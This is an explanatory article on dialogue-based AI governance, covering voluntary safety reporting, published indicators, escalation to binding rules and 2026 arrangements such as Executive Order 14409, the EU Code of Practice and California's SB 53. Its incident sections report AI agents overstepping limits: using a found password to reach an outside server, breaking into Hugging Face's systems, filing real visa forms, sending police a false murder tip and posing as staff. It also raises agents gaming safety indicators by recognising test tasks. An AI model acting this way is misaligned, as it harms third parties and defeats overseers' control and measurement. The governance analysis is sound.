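# Dialogue-based AI governance: voluntary safety reporting, published measures and escalation to binding rules

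## What dialogue-based governance is

Dialogue-based governance is a way of regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in which a public authority asks developers, the companies that train and release AI models, to cooperate voluntarily before it orders them to do anything. Developers tell the regulator about safety problems, agree with it on how to measure progress, and accept that the results will be public. The results are reviewed on a set date, and binding rules follow only if the review finds too little progress. Binding rules are legal duties whose breach can bring a penalty or an order. "Dialogue-based governance" is a descriptive label, not an established term, but most of its parts have long histories under other names.

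The approach mainly concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Companies have so far done much of their own oversight. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, described efforts to manage AI risks as "largely voluntary" and reported that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of them into law.

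### The five-step cycle

1. Request. The regulator asks developers for certain information and says what it hopes to see improve. No law compels an answer. A company that publicly agrees makes a voluntary commitment, a promise that no penalty directly enforces.
2. Safety report. A developer tells the regulator about an incident, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), a dangerous capability, or a worry that it has not resolved.
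3. Measurement and publication. The regulator and the developers agree on indicators, which are defined quantities for judging whether safety is improving, and record a baseline, the starting value. The results go on a dashboard, a regularly updated public page with the same indicators for every company.
4. Periodic review. A named body judges, on schedule, whether progress has been enough. The standard it applies is the sufficiency test.
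5. Escalation. If progress falls short, the regulator moves to stronger measures, ending in binding rules and penalties. The finding or event that starts this is the trigger.

In an invented example, a regulator called the Model Safety Office writes to five AI developers in January, asking them to report near misses that involve AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). In March an engineer at one of the developers, Larkfield, notices that an agent doing a routine programming job in a test environment found a password in a file and tried to use it to reach a server outside the test. A firewall blocked the attempt. Nobody outside Larkfield could have known about it, but the company sends the Office a two-page report on what the agent did and which safeguard stopped it. The Office passes an anonymous version to the other four companies, and two of them find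 the same behaviour in their own logs.

By May everyone has agreed to measure the number of attempts to get round an access restriction per 10,000 test tasks, which the Office chooses. Larkfield's baseline is 40. The Office publishes all five companies' figures every quarter and says in advance that it expects each company to reach half its baseline within a year.

At the review the following May, Larkfield is down to 16 and passes, as do two other developers. A fourth has gone from 44 to 39 and gets a written warning and ninety days to improve. The fifth stopped sending figures in the autumn. This is a harder problem, because it benefits from any public trust the others have earned while doing little of the work, and the others have begun to ask why they bother. The Office therefore uses a reserve power to make reporting a legal duty for all five, with fines for missing or false figures.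 It then starts the cycle again with a request about a different problem.

### The information gap

The Office had to ask because Larkfield knew things about its models that the Office did not. This difference in knowledge between a developer and its regulator is called the information gap. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how their models did on internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security and protecting trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing knowledge, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

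Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. After a public release, users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal use draws none of this scrutiny, even though companies may run internal models with fewer safeguards and let them edit code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that the problem is circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel companies to disclose. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must hand over trial protocols and results before they can sell a drug. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case,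 in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing that it existed.

Dialogue can begin with a request for information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that the request might cover a model's capabilities, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of it.

The information gap is an argument for disclosure, which a law can also compel. There are two narrower reasons to start with a voluntary request: a regulator that does not know what exists will struggle to specify what it wants, and people who are talking freely may mention things that no form asked about. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), which draws on interviews and observation in coal mines, nursing homes and other regulated businesses, offers some evidence for the second reason.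 Inspectors who acted like police officers learned little, while friendlier ones found that a mine's safety director, for example, would take them aside and show them a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. But the same passage adds that people confide in an inspector partly because they fear punishment themselves, so they would have less reason to do so if the agency never punished anyone.

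Honest disclosure is also limited by what developers know, and they do not fully understand their own models. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and *The Closing Window* notes that it is hard to translate a test score into a level of risk.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a well-informed regulator has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard statement of this difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

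The second half of the dilemma is about interests as much as engineering. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. So a constituency for the technology forms long before one for controlling it.

AI's rapid progress makes both halves of the problem worse. Legal scholars write about a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as legal institutions' structural inability to keep up with technological change. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Even carefully drafted rules can become outdated. Some existing rules, for example, apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have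 since found that they can also improve results by using more computation when the model answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make such thresholds less effective.

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma was to keep decisions correctable by holding several options open, avoiding dependence on any one of them, and continuing to look for errors. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this remedy. The five-step cycle fits the remedy fairly well, since an indicator is easier to replace than a statute. It fits less well with Collingridge's worry about entrenchment, because hospitals, banks and software firms keep building on the models while safety reporting remains voluntary.

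Parson thinks experience since the 1970s shows that the dilemma is real but less crippling than its starkest form suggests. Industrial countries have cut air pollution, because even new technologies mostly emitted familiar substances. They have kept civil aviation very safe, because a limited number of technically competent organisations run systems with layers of backup. They have done worse with risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI. But only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so an AI regulator, much like an aviation regulator, has a limited number of organisations to oversee. Parson also warns that when regulation lags and then catches up, as it did with pollution, it counts as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

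### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

Several older approaches resemble dialogue-based governance and are easy to confuse with it. Three questions help distinguish them: who writes the standard, who checks whether companies meet it, and what happens to a company that fails.

| Approach | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The company or its trade association | The company or the association | Whatever the industry decides |
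| Soft law | Standards bodies, professional associations, or a government issuing guidance | Often nobody; sometimes a private certifier | No direct government penalty; perhaps a lost certificate or a damaged reputation |
| Co-regulation | Industry drafts, the state approves | Industry first, the regulator behind it | The state can enforce the approved rules |
| Management-based regulation | The law requires a risk plan; the company fills it in | The company, often with a regulator or auditor looking over the plan | A legal penalty for a missing or neglected plan |
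| Comply or explain | A regulator or an official code-writing body | Investors, the public or the regulator, reading the explanation | The company must publish its reasons; silence is the breach |
| Prescriptive rules | A legislature or regulator | The regulator | A fine, an order or a ban |
| Dialogue-based governance | The regulator and developers agree indicators | The regulator, the public and a scheduled review | Escalation, ending in binding rules |

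Soft law is the broadest of these categories. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* defines it, following the law professor Gary Marchant, as frameworks that set out real expectations but "are not directly enforceable by government". Examples include codes of conduct and the technical standards behind Wi-Fi. The first three steps of the cycle are soft law by this definition. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, describes government as a "facilitator of ongoing dialogue". But Thierer argues against new top-down mandates and relies for a backstop mainly on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and product recalls, which courts and agencies apply after something has gone wrong. Dialogue-based governance instead holds new rules in reserve and sets a date for deciding whether to use them.

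Management-based regulation is probably the approach most similar to dialogue-based governance. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend it for AI because the technology is too varied for a regulator to prescribe one correct way of building it. For example, they note that banning race as a variable does little if the model picks up the same pattern from zip codes. They would instead require each company to identify its own risks, write procedures for them and keep both up to date. They can cite results from other fields, including lower toxic air pollution in American states that required prevention plans and fewer foodborne illnesses after food-safety planning became compulsory. However, those plans were mandatory from the start, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a regulator only asks.

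*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) shares most of the diagnosis above. It assumes that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature and that regulators lack expertise and access. But it still recommends starting with mandatory high-level principles (for instance, that a system be "safe and secure") and close supervision of how companies meet them, then adding more detailed rules as the regulator learns. This is because it also assumes that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest. If that is right, limited knowledge justifies wording a duty loosely but is a poor reason to make it optional. Anyone who prefers to start with voluntary requests has to believe either that the incentives are better than this or that the prospect of later rules can correct them.

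### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

The theory behind the second of those beliefs is responsive regulation. As Ayres and Braithwaite set it out, a regulator begins with persuasion and gets tougher only with companies that do not respond. They draw this as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of it. The width of each layer shows the share of cases handled there. The regulator moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

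The case for this shape is that managers want profits, but many also want to obey the law and to think well of themselves. Managers seeking profit will exploit a regulator that only persuades, while punishing first will insult those who want to comply. Punishment is also expensive, and an inspectorate that prosecutes by habit spends "more time in court than in mines". The middle layers are needed because a single drastic penalty is hard to use. Few governments will take a television station off the air over a modest offence, and the station's managers know that. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed regulations to keep up.

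They also drew a second pyramid, for whole industries, which is a closer precedent for the five-step cycle. Its lowest level is self-regulation. The second is enforced self-regulation, a form of co-regulation in which each firm writes its own rules, a public authority ratifies them, and the state steps in if the firm does not enforce them. The top two levels are direct commands from the state, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment.

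The fit with AI is not exact. Mine inspectors were persuading people to obey existing laws, and they could already use the upper layers of the pyramid. An AI regulator that asks for safety reports may have no such law behind it, in which case a legislature would have to create those layers. The theory was also tentative when it appeared. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (Braithwaite, 1990) drew on a study of 96 Australian agencies, which found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies got better results. Friendliness between regulator and business is also a danger, and Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, argues that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party joins them. In the five-step cycle, the dashboard has to let that third party in by giving journalists, researchers and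 rival companies information they can check.

The Larkfield story went smoothly because it rested on three assumptions. The first is that companies share information honestly. The engineer's discovery reached the Office, but Larkfield could have fixed the fault and kept quiet. The second is that the measures are valid. The fall from 40 to 16 was good news only if the agents had become safer, and Larkfield might have got the same figure from an agent that had learned to recognise the Office's test tasks. Models are increasingly able to tell tests apart from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The third is that companies expect the regulator to carry out its threats. The Office had a power in reserve and used it. If all five developers had been sure that it never would, the others could have followed the one that stopped sending figures, without fear of a penalty.

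## Existing arrangements and how voluntary they are

The line between requests and orders is less clear in real arrangements than in the Larkfield story. One company may be formally free to refuse a request but risk losing a government contract or delaying a launch if it does. Another may be legally required to publish a safety plan but be almost free to choose what goes into it. People call both arrangements "voluntary", so it helps to ask what the authority wants, who sees the answers, who reviews them, and what happens to a company that refuses.

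### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, but one section covers frontier models. It tells officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The section also tells officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

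Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a window before public release. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait much longer. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had a 90-day window.

On paper, a developer can refuse to take part. Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and The Next Web took this to mean that companies could decline without penalty. But a legal commentary on Mondaq warned that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. TechTarget raised the same concern about companies that sell, or hope to sell, to federal agencies.

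Two events in June supported doubts about how voluntary these arrangements are. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes both. In the middle of the month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take its two best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI, under government pressure, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the Anthropic shutdown lasted nineteen days and the restricted OpenAI release two weeks.

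Neither episode was a punishment for refusing the 30-day review, since the framework did not exist yet. But any developer deciding in August whether to hand over a model would have remembered both. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 cites, calls the result a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House believes that its model threatens national security. This arrangement lacks the middle layers of the enforcement pyramid. In June the government went directly from making requests to switching products off, and it had published no criteria for either.

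The framework did little to clear this up. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials announced they had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, attended a closed meeting at the White House to discuss the details. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been finished. Two of them told reporters that this round of testing would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exemption is awkward because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

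CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking for its release. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, an unusual range in American technology policy. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but objected that the public could not hold the process to account and that a framework only the largest companies had read would help those companies against smaller and open-source rivals. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same point about competition.

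De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable in principle and asks what a fair one would have to make public: which abilities bring a model under review, how long a review can last, how officials choose trusted partners, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. American export controls offer a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds for them, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The AI benchmark's questions can reasonably be kept secret too, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. But this doesn't justify hiding the length of a review or the number of models officials have held back.

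It is also unclear who would review the framework. According to 高, the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary share the lead. De Mooy adds that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the government's testing centre for AI models to stop publishing its assessments.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a second American arrangement. Trump posted it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new term for AI of any kind. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen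 Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among the signatories.

The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, goes through its four "layers" of control:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into other systems.
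2. An internal checking team. It tests whether those controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems they found.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. It assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from everyone above and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Large banks have long arranged their controls in a similar way, and it is a sensible design. The second layer resembles internal audit in other industries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that such a team reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026,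 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal audit team reporting to the board might have made those warnings harder to ignore.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of these practices in place. The Commitment may therefore have changed less than the ceremony suggested. Still, a company that has publicly committed to a practice may find it harder to drop quietly when money is short.

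The larger weakness is that none of the four layers sends anything beyond the company's board, either to a government agency or to the public. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but they set no indicator, baseline or date by which an outsider would judge them. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. A developer loses nothing by refusing to sign, and one that signs but neglects the third layer loses nothing unless the neglect is discovered.

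Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding", which in practice means it is not legally binding. Still, six chief executives and presidents signed their own names, which puts their reputations at stake. But their reputations will suffer only if people can see that they have broken a promise, and the Commitment gives the public no regular way to see this. There may also be some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can treat a company's false public promise as a deceptive practice. However, Duball points out that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

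Trump also gave a reason for leaving the job to the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He is describing the same information gap, but using it as an argument against outside inspection. That seems inconsistent with the Commitment's third layer, which depends on outsiders examining the models.

The signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense, but they set no date or test for deciding. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the agreement a start, and Amodei's company has separately asked for mandatory testing. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as largely settled. Trump opposes new legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so a developer has little reason to fear that falling short of the agreement would make a federal law more likely.

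In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the document as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the American broadcaster NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. They disagree about what should come next, but both views are consistent with describing the document as self-regulation, signed by six companies with the president as a witness.

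### The European Union's Code of Practice

In the European Union the binding law came first. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. It does not specify how much testing or protection is enough.

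Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it will assess and limit risks, and reassesses it at least once a year. It gives the framework to the European Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each new model that falls under the chapter. The public sees less than the Office does, since developers need only publish summaries, and only where that would help to manage the risks.

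Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the AI Act applies to them either way. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that stays outside the Code has to show by other means that it meets its legal duties, and the Commission warned that such companies might receive more requests for information. Signing does not prove that a company complies, but it gives the company an accepted way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

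The duties took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It promised that during that year it would assume good faith if signatories of the Code had not carried out every commitment straight away, and would help them finish. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

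This is probably the nearest real example of dialogue backed by a credible threat. The important difference from the five-step cycle is that the soft period ended on a fixed date, with no need for a review of progress. Legislators had set the date in advance, so developers could not expect to win another year of leniency by promising improvement. The disadvantage is that the date would have been the same however well or badly the companies had done. It is also hard to tell how much the cooperative year improved safety, since most of the discussion between the AI Office and the signatories was private.

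### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

The European Code lets companies choose how to satisfy a law. Three American state measures, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, instead require a safety plan and let the company write it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a developer must publish a framework covering, among other things, how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, how it uses outside evaluators and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. It must then follow the framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also report certain serious incidents to the state and submit summaries of its assessments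 of internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same basic design. It adds a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Anyone can read the plans, which is an improvement on the Joint Commitment, but the state does not approve them in advance, as it would under enforced self-regulation. Under SB 53, a company that writes a modest plan and keeps to it complies fully. A more ambitious rival that promises monthly tests and runs only ten in a year might have broken the law, which gives lawyers an incentive to remove promises from the plans.

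Law and public scrutiny offer some protection against empty safety frameworks. SB 53 lists the topics that a framework must cover, forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. Customers and journalists can also compare companies' frameworks. How well these protections work depends on what companies put in the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies that had published frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, to assess how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They observe that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a means of external accountability, although companies first wrote them as voluntary commitments.

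The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to fall under SB 53's main duties, and far less for the biggest. For those companies, the embarrassment of a public case probably matters more than the money.

Even so, the state laws may have a wider effect. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has argued that states such as California, New York and Illinois should pass similar laws and that Congress should then adopt their shared content as a national standard. If that worked, plans that started as voluntary commitments would become federal duties without Congress having to start from scratch. In December 2025, however, the White House ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and it has considered using federal funding to pressure those states.

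### Japan, India and Britain

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed in 2025, requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance and advice. This legal duty puts less pressure on companies than Executive Order 14409 did in the United States, where developers had no duty to take part but had strong reasons to worry about refusing. The Act itself gives Japanese companies little reason to cooperate, though they may do so anyway because many of them deal with the same ministries on other matters. Japan has also backed softer measures abroad, including the reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs for AI companies.

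India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, advise against a separate AI law for now, on the grounds that existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer rights cover many of the harms. They recommend that companies adopt voluntary safeguards, publish transparency reports and give users a way to complain. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and a group of senior officials to coordinate policy. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, but they can be penalized under existing laws if their products do harm. This approach suits familiar problems such as fraud better than dangerous capabilities that nobody has misused yet.

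Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes some of the results. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. Ministers have talked for years about a bill covering the most powerful systems, but in late 2026 the government chose to seek international principles first. This order has a practical basis, because most leading developers are American and a British law on its own would have limited reach. However, it also makes progress on British rules depend on other governments, which may not want any rules.

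The ten Dumfries House Principles followed in early December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to them, two months after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text, not the British government, as the headline might suggest. A royal invitation may be hard to turn down, but neither the King nor the foundation can regulate a developer that breaks its commitments.

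### Where each arrangement falls short of the cycle

The table sets these arrangements against the five steps. "Partly" means that something resembles the step without doing its whole job.

| Arrangement | Request | Safety report | Measurement and publication | Periodic review | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Yes | Partly: the government can test the model | No: the benchmark and framework are secret | No | Partly: officials have other powers but no published trigger |
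| Joint Commitment | Yes | No: reports go to the company's board | No | No | No: only a mention of possible laws |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly: signing is optional, the duties behind it are not | Yes, to the AI Office | Partly: companies choose many measures and publish summaries | Partly: companies reassess their own frameworks | Yes, since August 2026 |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | No: the duty comes first | Yes, to the state | Partly: plans are public, but there are no common indicators | Partly: companies review their own plans | Partly: fines for breaking the plan, whatever its quality |
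| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes, as a duty without penalties | Partly: the government can investigate harms | No | No | No |
| India's guidelines | Yes | Partly: a proposed incident database | Partly: voluntary transparency reports | No | Partly: existing laws only |
| Britain | Yes | Partly: testing by agreement | Partly: the Institute publishes some results | No | No |

In Europe and the American states, where the arrangements carry real penalties, legislators imposed the duties from the start rather than asking first and finding the answers inadequate. Where governments have only asked, as in the Joint Commitment, India and Britain, they have not decided what answer would be bad enough to prompt a law. So none of these cases has yet tested whether a scheduled review can turn a disappointing result into a binding rule.

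The gap in the third column comes earlier and may be easier to fill. No arrangement here requires every developer to publish the same indicators against a recorded baseline. California can check whether a company kept its promise, and the NSA can check whether a model passed a secret test, but the public could not learn from either check whether the industry was safer this year than last. The EU's AI Office is perhaps in the best position to change this, because it already receives reports from most of the leading developers and could ask them all to include the same few figures.

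## Reporting safety concerns to a regulator

A regulator that wants safety reports first has to decide what it wants to hear about. A developer could report at least four kinds of thing:

- Harm that has happened. A model's actions injured someone, damaged a computer system or cost somebody money.
- A near miss. A safeguard or luck prevented the harm.
- A dangerous capability. In testing, a model proved able to do something dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, although nobody has used it that way.
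- A staff concern. Someone who works on the models thinks that a safeguard is weak or that colleagues rushed a test, perhaps without any event to point to.

The idea that frontier developers should report much more than harm owes a lot to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from released systems. They wanted developers to report near misses, safety test results, signs of abilities such as deception or weapons development, and failures of their own safety procedures. Three of the ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

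There is still no standard definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses one based on effects, which covers both harm and near misses. In October 2026, three American agencies (the standards institute NIST, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA) based theirs on the AI agent's actions instead. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

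The table shows roughly which of five events a regulator would hear about under each definition.

| Event | Harm only | Harm or near miss | Control incident or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent breaks into another company's systems | Depends on what counts as harm | Yes | Yes |
| An agent sends the police a false tip, which ends up marked as spam | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
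| A firewall stops an agent from using a password it found | No | Yes | Yes |
| In a test, a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen | No | Probably not | No |
| An engineer thinks that nobody reads the monitoring alerts | No | No | No |

A regulator would like to hear about the pathogen advice and the unread alerts before anything has gone wrong. None of the three definitions covers them, because each is limited to events, so a reporting form needs separate questions about capabilities and concerns.

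Even a careful definition leaves room for argument. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave some agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how the agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they tried to get into restricted areas and posed as staff. Nobody had told them to do that, but a company that preferred not to report it could argue that the agents were following the instruction never to give up.

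### What came to light in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be because legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm" before the bill passed, as the California Assembly's analysis records. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside that definition.

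The governor's office told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed. The site also lists later cases that the law missed. Models from Anthropic and Meta had gained access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which nobody had disclosed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

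Anthropic made a broader disclosure on 9 October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

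Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip falsely claiming to have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions had banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip is a borderline control incident because the model broke no explicit rule. But the American definition also covers implicit policies, and few operators would need to tell an agent not to invent evidence in a murder case.

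According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic had also briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its own models.

The federal government responded quickly but not very consistently. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The day after his appointment, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices, which are voluntary. The agencies advise companies to limit what agents can reach, monitor them, keep evidence, tell affected parties, notify the government and share information with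 the public.

Developers reported quite a lot in 2026 without a clear legal duty to. But the known cases are a biased sample, because many of them affected an outside organisation that might have noticed and spoken up. Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. There is no such pressure when a firewall stops an agent inside a company. Outsiders cannot tell how many such incidents went unreported, and in the German case even an incident with an outside victim stayed undisclosed for months.

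### Designing the channel

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues adapt for AI the adverse-event reporting systems that doctors, drug companies and transport firms have used for decades. A regulator designing such a system must decide which events to cover, what information to request, who reports and how quickly, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

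Developers are well placed to report safety concerns because they hold the logs, but others should be able to report too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government testers as well as from AI firms. Accepting reports from all of these sources also lets the regulator check developers' own accounts.

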